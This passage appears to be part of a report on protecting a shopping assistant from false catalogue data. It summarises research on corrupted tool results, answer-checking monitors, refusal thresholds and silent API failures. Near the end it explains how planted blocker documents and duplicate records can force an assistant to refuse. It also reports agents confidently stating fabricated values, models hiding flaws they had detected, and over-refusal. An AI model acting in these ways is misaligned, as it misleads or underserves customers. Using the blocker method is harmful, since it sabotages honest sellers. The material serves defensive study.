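Past stock figures are less useful, because a jump from 0 to 40 looks like a delivery. The shop can check whether there was one, because the current stock should equal the earlier stock plus deliveries and returns, minus sales and known losses. If the warehouse has received no kettles since the count reached 0, and no customer has returned any, the figure of 40 is false. This check works only if the person who changed the stock field can't also change the delivery records. Similarly, the price history is useful only if the person who changed the price can't also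 change the history.

### Using another supplier's data

Other companies' data is little help in checking this shop's own price or stock. It is more useful for facts that are the same everywhere, such as the kettle's capacity or whether the manufacturer still makes it. A current product list from the manufacturer could disprove the rival's claim that the K-200 has been discontinued.

The manufacturer's recommended price can also serve as a rough comparison. If it is 85 euros, a listed price of 19 euros is worth checking, but 69 euros isn't.

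The shop can download such a file in advance, so the check adds little delay to an answer, though the file may be a day old. The check doesn't cover every product, because a shop's own-brand products have no outside supplier and small manufacturers may not publish a usable file. The software also has to match products correctly, or it may compare the K-200 with the K-210. The shop may have built its K-200 record from the same supplier's file, in which case a match adds no evidence.

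### When the table is correct but the tool is wrong

A false value can also arise between the database and the model, for example in a faulty cache. The K-200's price field might be correct while the tool that reads it returns 19 euros. Tao and Yin simulate this with ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks for agents. In one task, the agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The benchmark's software runs the agent's tool on the correct table, then changes the result before the agent sees it. If the correct result is Store B with $450,000, the agent sees Store A with the same amount.

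There is no sign of an error, and the amount is genuine. If a faulty tool returned the K-210's price of 69 euros for the K-200, a price history wouldn't reveal the error either, because that is an ordinary price for a kettle. An agent in the test can still find the right answer by reading the table's rows.

On 118 tasks, agents built on a GPT model gave the right answer 92% to 99% of the time when the tools worked. False tool results lowered accuracy by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on which of three frameworks connected the model to its tools. When an agent received a false value, it gave the false answer without checking it or noticing a problem in 27%, 38% or 53% of cases, depending on the framework. On a smaller set of 34 numerical tasks, this rate averaged 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 40% for Qwen3.6 and 62% for GPT-5.4-mini.

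Tao and Yin then tested whether a second attempt helped. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 118 tasks and always kept the second answer.

| Method | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Two attempts, with no instruction to check | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Second attempt told to check the first answer | 90% | 34 seconds |
| The same, with a checklist for both attempts | 97% | 40 seconds |

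The plain second attempt did so well because the software changed only one result per task, so the agent could read correct data afterwards. Automatic scoring may partly explain the poor score for checking the first answer. When people scored 20 tasks by hand, both methods reached 100%.

In another experiment, the researchers controlled what agents could see on their second attempt. They used 24 questions about three public datasets and ran each second attempt twice. With correct data, agents that started again answered all 48 cases correctly, and agents that reviewed their earlier work got 47 right. When every copy of the needed value was false, both groups got all 48 wrong.

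The researchers also corrupted later tool results throughout the main tasks. At the highest setting, the software changed every result that matched its target. Nearly all the agents checked their work, but 3% to 38% of those that received false data still gave the false answer, depending on the method and the kind of task. The 38% comes from just 13 tasks that required several tables.

Across all the settings, the agent ran a check but still gave a false answer in 101 of 1,572 runs. In 78 of those, every relevant check returned false data. Among the other 23, the researchers' software could identify only one run in which the agent had seen the correct answer. The agents therefore rarely rejected good evidence, because their checks mostly failed to provide any.

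Querying a shop's catalogue again may help with an intermittent cache error, but it doesn't help if the price field itself has been changed. ToxicBench can't show how much a separate source would help, because every check in its main tasks used the same underlying tables. Those tables were also small, with at most 12 rows each.

### When the check itself fails

Even without an attack, a live query can time out, return an error or deliver only part of the data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately caused these ordinary technical failures while agents worked with files, databases and web services. Four models completed 2,100 runs, and the share of runs ending in a confident wrong answer ranged from 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B.

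The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned incomplete data that looked normal, 38.3% of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. When the system denied access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact, and agents mostly admitted they couldn't get the data.

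To confirm this, the researchers kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. Answers were wrong in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it returned an explicit statement that the data was unavailable. A shop should therefore let a failed stock query return a clear error. If the software silently substitutes the catalogue's old figure, the assistant is more likely to treat it as current.

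Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor to catch the wrong answers. Once an error has appeared, a stronger model reviews each of the agent's steps and can suggest a correction. The monitor then checks the final answer:

1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
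3. For a total, an average or a count, code repeats the calculation from the data the agent received.
4. For answers that get this far, a model checks whether the agent answered the question it was asked.

When the monitor rejects an answer, the agent can revise it once. With the monitor, the share of wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The monitor added about 6.4 model calls per run, mostly to review the agent's steps. An earlier version only asked a model whether the answer was made up. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

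With partial data, the monitor only lowered the share from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of these 324 runs because no error had appeared. When it did check, the total of $32,000 matched the rows the agent had received. Telling agents never to make up a value didn't help with partial data either, because the agents hadn't detected that anything was missing.

### How purchase protocols obtain the price

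When a customer decides to buy, current protocols leave the price to the merchant. The Agentic Commerce Protocol is an open standard that, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, Stripe created with OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* describes how a purchase in ChatGPT works under it. For the K-200, the steps would be these:

1. ChatGPT sends the merchant the kettle's identifier and a quantity of one. It doesn't send a price.
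2. The merchant's system returns the cart with the current price, any tax and the total. If the kettle is sold out, the reply includes an out-of-stock error.
3. If the customer changes the address or the delivery option, the merchant returns the whole cart again with new totals.
4. The customer clicks "Buy", ChatGPT sends the payment details, and the merchant either confirms the order or reports an error.

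The assistant can also request the cart again at any point to verify the price, as the reference for the Agentic Commerce Protocol suggests.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) works in much the same way. Salesforce's *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Integration* names Google as the first platform to use it. Under UCP's *Checkout Capability*, the assistant's platform sends an identifier and a quantity, and the merchant returns the price, the totals and any stock errors. The customer must confirm the order in a trusted interface, unless the platform supports an extension for signed authorisations.

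The August 2026 version of UCP also covers outdated units of sale. If a platform tries to order screws by the pound when the merchant sells them by the kilogram, the merchant must reply with its actual terms and not repeat the rejected ones.

These rules protect the customer from paying a price that exists only in the assistant's copy of the catalogue, but they don't check the price the assistant quoted earlier. UCP recommends that product files match the prices at checkout, but doesn't require it. It forbids a platform from completing an order on its own if the merchant's total doesn't equal the sum of its parts. With 5 euros for delivery, a 79-euro kettle costs 84 euros and a 19-euro kettle costs 24, so both carts pass this check.

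The merchant never receives the quoted price, so only the platform can notice that it differs from the price at checkout. The platform could store the quoted price of 19 euros and compare the two. A gap of 60 euros would be good evidence of a false record, and the platform could check that record before quoting it to anyone else.

Starting a checkout for every question about a price would be impractical. Shopify limits checkout requests more strictly than cart requests, and tells developers to create a checkout only when the customer is ready to buy. An assistant can query carts more often, but they are less reliable. In the cart format published on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, totals are estimates until checkout.

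### The right charge after a wrong answer

A checkout can correct the price of the kettle in the cart, but it can't detect that a false statement led the customer to choose it. The table applies only if the merchant's own systems are correct.

| False answer | What the customer may do | What the checkout shows | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The K-200 costs 19 euros | Tries to buy it | 79 euros | Wasted time, or a purchase the customer wouldn't have planned at 79 euros |
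| The K-200 is in stock | Tries to buy it | Out of stock | Wasted time, and perhaps a missed offer elsewhere |
| The K-200 has been discontinued | Buys the rival's kettle for 75 euros | 75 euros, in stock | The wrong kettle, at the right price |
| The K-200 costs 119 euros | Buys a different kettle | That kettle's correct price | A worse choice, and a lost sale for the K-200's seller |

Seeing the true price may not undo the effect of the false one. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite earlier research in which buyers who chose a product based on a low initial price tended to keep that choice even after they saw the full cost. That research concerned extra fees, but a jump from 19 to 79 euros would probably put off more people.

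Signed records leave the same gap. Every signed price and product can be correct even when a false claim led the customer to buy the rival's kettle, as in the tests with Google's Agent Payments Protocol.

The errors in the last two rows of the table are the hardest for a shop to discover. A false price of 19 euros attracts buyers, so the first one to reach the checkout can expose it. A false price of 119 euros, or a false claim that the kettle is no longer made, drives buyers away. Without a K-200 checkout, the shop has no true price to compare with the assistant's answer. To catch these errors, the shop has to consult the second source before the assistant replies.

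## Rules that make the assistant decline to answer

When a second source does not respond or contradicts the catalogue, the assistant needs a refusal rule, which states when it must say that it cannot confirm a fact. A good rule can stop it from quoting the K-200 kettle at 19 euros, but a false price of 69 euros is much harder to stop.

### Five conditions that software can test

The table gives five conditions a shop could use. The limits of 60 minutes and 50% are examples, and each shop would have to choose its own.

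| Condition | Test | What the assistant says |
|---|---|---|
| No record | A lookup by the K-200's identifier returns nothing | "I can't find the K-200 in this shop's catalogue." |
| Missing field | The stock field is empty or says "unknown" | "The K-200 costs 79 euros, but I can't confirm whether it's in stock." |
| Old timestamp | The merchant last confirmed the stock count more than 60 minutes ago | "I don't have a current stock figure for the K-200." |
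| Conflicting records | Two records for the same offer show different stock counts | "Our records disagree about whether the K-200 is in stock, so I can't confirm it." |
| Unusual value | The price is more than 50% below its 90-day median | "I can't confirm the K-200's price at the moment." |

Each sentence leaves out only the doubtful fact, so a customer can still hear the price when the stock count is missing. The last sentence omits the figure of 19 euros because a customer who hears it may remember it.

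The timestamp has to show when the merchant last confirmed the value. If the software resets every timestamp when it copies the catalogue, a week-old stock count will look current.

The missing-field rule can also handle the rival's claim that the K-200 has been discontinued. If the software accepts only the K-200's own fields as evidence, the assistant must say it can't confirm the claim. The planted duplicate triggers the conflict rule only if the software reads both records.

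### Questions the catalogue cannot answer

Code can easily detect an empty field, but it usually takes a model to work out which field the question needs, and models often miss the problem. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports goods and books. The models received the relevant records and the user's history, but no hint that anything was wrong. On average they pointed out the flaw in 51.5% of cases, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 60.0%.

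| Flaw in the request | Example | Pointed out | Used outside or invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A necessary detail is missing | A weight bench that can "support my weight", with no weight given | 10.0% | 15.2% |
| The request contradicts itself or the records | A pocket-sized item that holds a half-gallon jug | 62.9% | 11.4% |
| The records lack the information | Which knee pads are in a two-hour flash sale at a nearby shop | 76.8% | 17.9% |
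| The assistant can't or shouldn't do it | Schedule a delivery for Friday | 67.2% | 6.6% |

The question "When will the K-200 be back in stock?" belongs in the third row if the catalogue has no field for a restocking date. Models usually noticed this kind of flaw, but more than one answer in six still used facts from outside the records. Two older Llama models produced many of those answers. Across all kinds of request, they used outside facts in 46% and 54% of answers, compared with 2% to 13% for the other nine models. When a detail is missing, as in the first row, the assistant should ask the customer for it before considering whether to decline.

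Some models detected a flaw but didn't tell the user, much like those that flagged the fake bargain as suspicious and then bought it. Chen and colleagues could read the reasoning of seven models, and when that reasoning identified a flaw, the final answer left it out 26.9% of the time.

When the researchers removed irrelevant fields from the records in 400 requests, the average score for finding, explaining and handling the flaw rose from 0.53 to 0.67 out of 1. A shop can likewise send the model only the fields relevant to the question.

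### When an uncertain answer is worth giving

Some conditions for declining are matters of degree. A price 40% below normal is a little suspicious, and one 80% below is very suspicious. So the shop has to decide how confident the assistant must be before it answers.

Let *p* be the probability that the answer is correct, *b* the value of a correct answer and *c* the cost of a wrong one. On average, answering is worth

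*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

If declining is worth nothing, the assistant should answer only when this is above zero. That means *p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*. Adding *p* × *c* to both sides gives *p* × (*b* + *c*) > *c*, and so

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 9, the threshold is 9/10, or 90%. At that level, nine correct answers in ten gain a total of 9, and the one wrong answer loses 9.

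The table applies this threshold to the invented figures used earlier to estimate how suspicious a record is.

| Record | Chance that it is false | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 19 euros | 43% | 57% | Decline |
| Price of 19 euros during a sale | 7% | 93% | Answer |
| Price of 69 euros | 0.5% | 99.5% | Answer |
| 40 in stock | 0.5% | 99.5% | Answer |

The false price of 69 euros easily passes the rule because its record is complete, the timestamp is recent and the value is ordinary, so confidence stays at 99.5%. The assistant would withhold this price only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than 199 times the reward for a correct one. But the true price of 79 euros has the same confidence, so the assistant would then withhold that too, along with every other ordinary price in the shop.

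The threshold also needs a reliable estimate of confidence, and models are poor at estimating their own. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 model variants on questions with flawed or unclear source texts. When asked to state their confidence, the models gave the maximum value in over 73% of responses, although only 40% to 69% were right. A 90% threshold would let most of these responses through, whether or not they were right. A shop would do better to estimate confidence from its own price history and change log.

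### What a wrong answer can cost

The cost *c* depends on the question. A wrong stock count may only waste a customer's time, while a wrong statement about allergens could make somebody ill. If *c* is 99 times *b*, the threshold rises to 99%. A separate threshold for each field therefore makes sense.

A wrong answer can also cost money directly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, after a grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Under the policy on the airline's bereavement travel page, customers could not claim it after travelling. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused the partial refund.

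Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. If one wrong answer in 90 led to a bill for that total, wrong answers would cost an average of about 9 Canadian dollars each.

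The reply from Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page with the correct policy, but this did not help the airline, because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. A shop should therefore be wary of relying on a link to the product page to correct a wrong price.

Business Law Today points out that the tribunal's ruling is not a court decision. The case also did not involve a planted or altered record. Because the tribunal asked whether the company had taken reasonable care, a shop that tests for old, conflicting and unusual values might be in a better position than one that does no testing, but the case doesn't settle that.

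### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enough

The easiest way to add a refusal rule is to write it in the assistant's instructions. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tried this on three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, instructing them to decline if the retrieved passages didn't contain enough information.

The rule to decline worked well when the answer was missing, and the models answered at most 3% of those questions. Setiawan then replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible false one, and put that passage among four others that didn't contain the answer. The models answered 41.6% of these questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false value and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason step by step first made little difference.

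Under this instruction, the assistant declines when it has too little information to answer. The K-200's altered record contains enough, so a model can follow the instruction perfectly and still say 19 euros.

Setiawan also had each model answer the question without any passages, and made it decline if that answer disagreed with the one it gave with them. This cut the share of misleading questions that the models answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. The check would do little for prices, because models don't reliably remember them and the check accepts the passage's answer whenever a model isn't confident of its own.

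Models also often give the wrong reason for declining, which matters if the shop has a different sentence for each condition. Muhamed and colleagues told models to either answer or return a code for the reason they declined, such as missing or contradictory information. When an answer drew on several documents, the best model chose the right code in only 47.4% of the cases that called for one. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A shop can avoid the problem by having a program, rather than the model, test the condition and choose the sentence.

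### Tests for data that only looks complete

Shops often fetch records through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. An API can fail silently by returning a normal-looking result that doesn't answer the request. For example, if a customer asks how many kettles under 50 euros are in stock and the API doesn't apply the price limit, it returns the number of all kettles in stock, with no error.

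Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested 15 public research APIs and found silent failures in 11. Ten ignored at least one misspelt or misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, reported 2,921,148 results instead of 4,225. Other APIs cut a list short without indicating it, or ignored a filter whose value contained a typo.

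The researchers' software, SilentGuard, detects such faults with invariants, conditions that hold whenever an API works correctly. It sits between the model and the API and uses three main tests:

- **Parameter check:** reject any request with a filter name that the API's published list doesn't contain.
- **Value swap:** repeat the request with a different filter value. If the count stays the same, the API has probably ignored the filter. This caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names.
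- **Count identity:** check that the records that meet a condition and those that don't add up to the total.

The count identity is

*N*(*F* and *C*) + *N*(*F* and not *C*) = *N*(*F*)

*N* is the number of records the API reports, *C* is the condition under test, and *F* is the other conditions. In the kettle example, *C* is "under 50 euros" and *F* is "kettle, in stock". If 120 kettles are in stock and 30 of them cost less than 50 euros, a working API gives 30 + 90 = 120. An API that ignores the price condition gives 120 + 120 = 240 instead.

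### A warning, permission to decline, or a block

Dip and colleagues then tested what should happen after a check fails. They used a simulated catalogue of 400 records with deliberate faults instead of the 15 public APIs, and asked seven open models how many records met certain conditions.

| What the software did | Wrong answers with faults | Range across models | Correct answers without faults |
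|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warned the model that the result had failed a check | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warned it and allowed the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the number | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

A warning alone hardly helped. With an earlier version of the check, models still reported the suspect number in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. Permission to decline helped a lot, but only together with evidence of a fault. With a prompt that urged caution without any failed check, 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

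Even with both a warning and permission, the rate of wrong answers depended on the model. Among three newer models, it was 2.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 35.9% for Terra and 45.1% for Luna. When the software withheld the number, the rate was at most 1.4% for all three.

To enforce the rule, SilentGuard removes any number that fails the check before the model sees it. If the model still answers with a number that hasn't passed, the software rejects the answer. After two rejections, the software replies that the count cannot be determined. Hiding the number matters because, in a version that left it visible, models kept trying other requests until one passed, and 8.8% of answers were wrong.

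SilentGuard mostly avoided errors by declining to answer. When there was a fault, it gave no number in 95.8% of cases, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on *b* and *c*. The table uses the researchers' estimates for a catalogue in which a quarter of requests meet a fault, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 9.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Total value |
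|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 68 | 22 | 10 | −131 |
| SilentGuard | 65 | 2 | 33 | +45 |

SilentGuard prevents about 20 wrong answers but loses about three correct ones. The unchecked assistant would be better only if a wrong answer did less than about 15% as much harm as a correct answer does good.

An assistant that initially declines can sometimes still reach a correct answer. In a test on nine of the real APIs, the researchers gave models documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Most of the improvement came from the parameter check, because a model that receives a clear error can correct its request.

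Automatic repair is riskier. The researchers built a version that calculated a replacement number whenever a check failed. On 216 tasks with new kinds of fault, 49 of its replacements were wrong, although it had marked them as verified.

None of these rules catches a false record. If someone changes the K-200's price from 79 to 19 euros, the API applies every filter correctly to the false price. Suppose the K-200 is one of the 120 kettles in stock. The number under 50 euros rises from 30 to 31 and the number of others falls from 90 to 89, so the counts still add up to 120. Dip and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call such a fault a "consistent lie".

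### Needless refusals

The threshold formula assumed that declining costs nothing. In practice, a customer who hears "I can't confirm the price" may leave. If declining costs *d*, the assistant should answer whenever doing so is worth more than −*d*, and the threshold becomes

*p* > (*c* − *d*) / (*b* + *c*)

With *b* = 1, *c* = 9 and *d* = 1, it falls from 90% to 80%.

A rule can make the assistant withhold many true prices and still be worth having. In the earlier example, 150 of the 349 very low prices were false and 199 were true. If customers ask about each record once, the rule avoids a loss of 150 × 9 = 1,350 and gives up correct answers worth 199. When *d* is 1, the refusals subtract another 349, leaving a net gain of 802.

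Models that decide for themselves when to refuse can do so far too often. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, GPT-4o refused over 60% of the questions it could have answered and missed only 4.3% of the cases that called for a refusal. The researchers had deliberately made the answerable questions slightly unclear, so ordinary questions about kettles should cause fewer refusals.

Newer models have the same problem when a prompt encourages it. Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the count check themselves. When there were faults, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but when there were none, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because the models mostly declined. By contrast, Chen and colleagues did not tell their models to look for flaws, and only 24 of 4,400 answers to valid requests (0.55%) reported one. But these models also missed about half of the real flaws.

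Irrelevant search results can also cause needless refusals. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models given unhelpful passages may refuse questions they could answer without them. A shopping assistant might likewise decline a simple question about how a kettle works if its search returns five records for lids and descalers.

### Planted text that makes the assistant refuse

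An attacker may want the assistant to decline to answer. If it can't confirm the K-200's price but can confirm a rival's, some customers will buy the rival's kettle.

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed in *Machine Against the RAG* that one planted text, which they call a blocker document, can stop an assistant from answering a particular question. The genuine texts stay in the database, and the search still retrieves most of them. A business owner might do this, for example, to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, a motive they mention.

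The attacker doesn't need to know which model the assistant uses, but must be able to question it and edit the planted text repeatedly. A marketplace seller can often do both. As in PoisonedRAG, the text begins with the target question. A program then changes the rest piece by piece and keeps the changes that bring the assistant's reply closer to a refusal. In tests on six small open models, this blocked answers to between 28% and 73% of the questions the assistant had previously answered.

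The attack was much less effective on other models. A text built for one of the six never blocked more than 19% of questions on another. When the researchers targeted GPT-4o directly, they blocked one question in ten. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) reports that an earlier blocking method has become much less effective against the latest models, but it also presents a new one. In the new method, the planted text surrounds a harmless question with a subject that models are trained to avoid. Because companies train their models to avoid similar subjects, a text built on one model can also work on others.

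Harmful text may cause refusals even without such tuning. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama 3 8B refused harmless questions much more often as the share of harmful retrieved passages grew. A Qwen model was much less affected.

An attacker can more easily make the assistant decline by triggering the shop's own refusal rules. For example, a seller who can create a second K-200 record with a different price can trigger the conflict rule without any tuning. Since code enforces the rule, this works whichever model the shop uses. The table shows how an attacker might trigger each condition and how the shop could make that harder.

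| Condition | How an attacker could trigger it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| No record | Delete the record, or push it out of the search results | Restrict deletion, and look the product up by identifier |
| Missing field or old timestamp | Change the K-200's record, or block its updates | Restrict who can write to the record, and report failed updates |
| Conflicting records | Add a second K-200 record | Compare only records that the K-200's own merchant controls |
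| Unusual value | Change the price, or add listings that shift the normal range | Calculate the range from the K-200's own past prices |

Refusals are harder to notice than wrong answers because, as Shafran and colleagues point out, a refusal contains no claim to check and assistants often decline for innocent reasons. A refusal can also drive customers away before they reach the checkout, just as a false price of 119 euros can. The shop should therefore count refusals for each product and record which condition caused each one. If the assistant usually declines 1% of questions about the K-200 and the figure jumps to 30% overnight, staff can look for a record or review that appeared that day.
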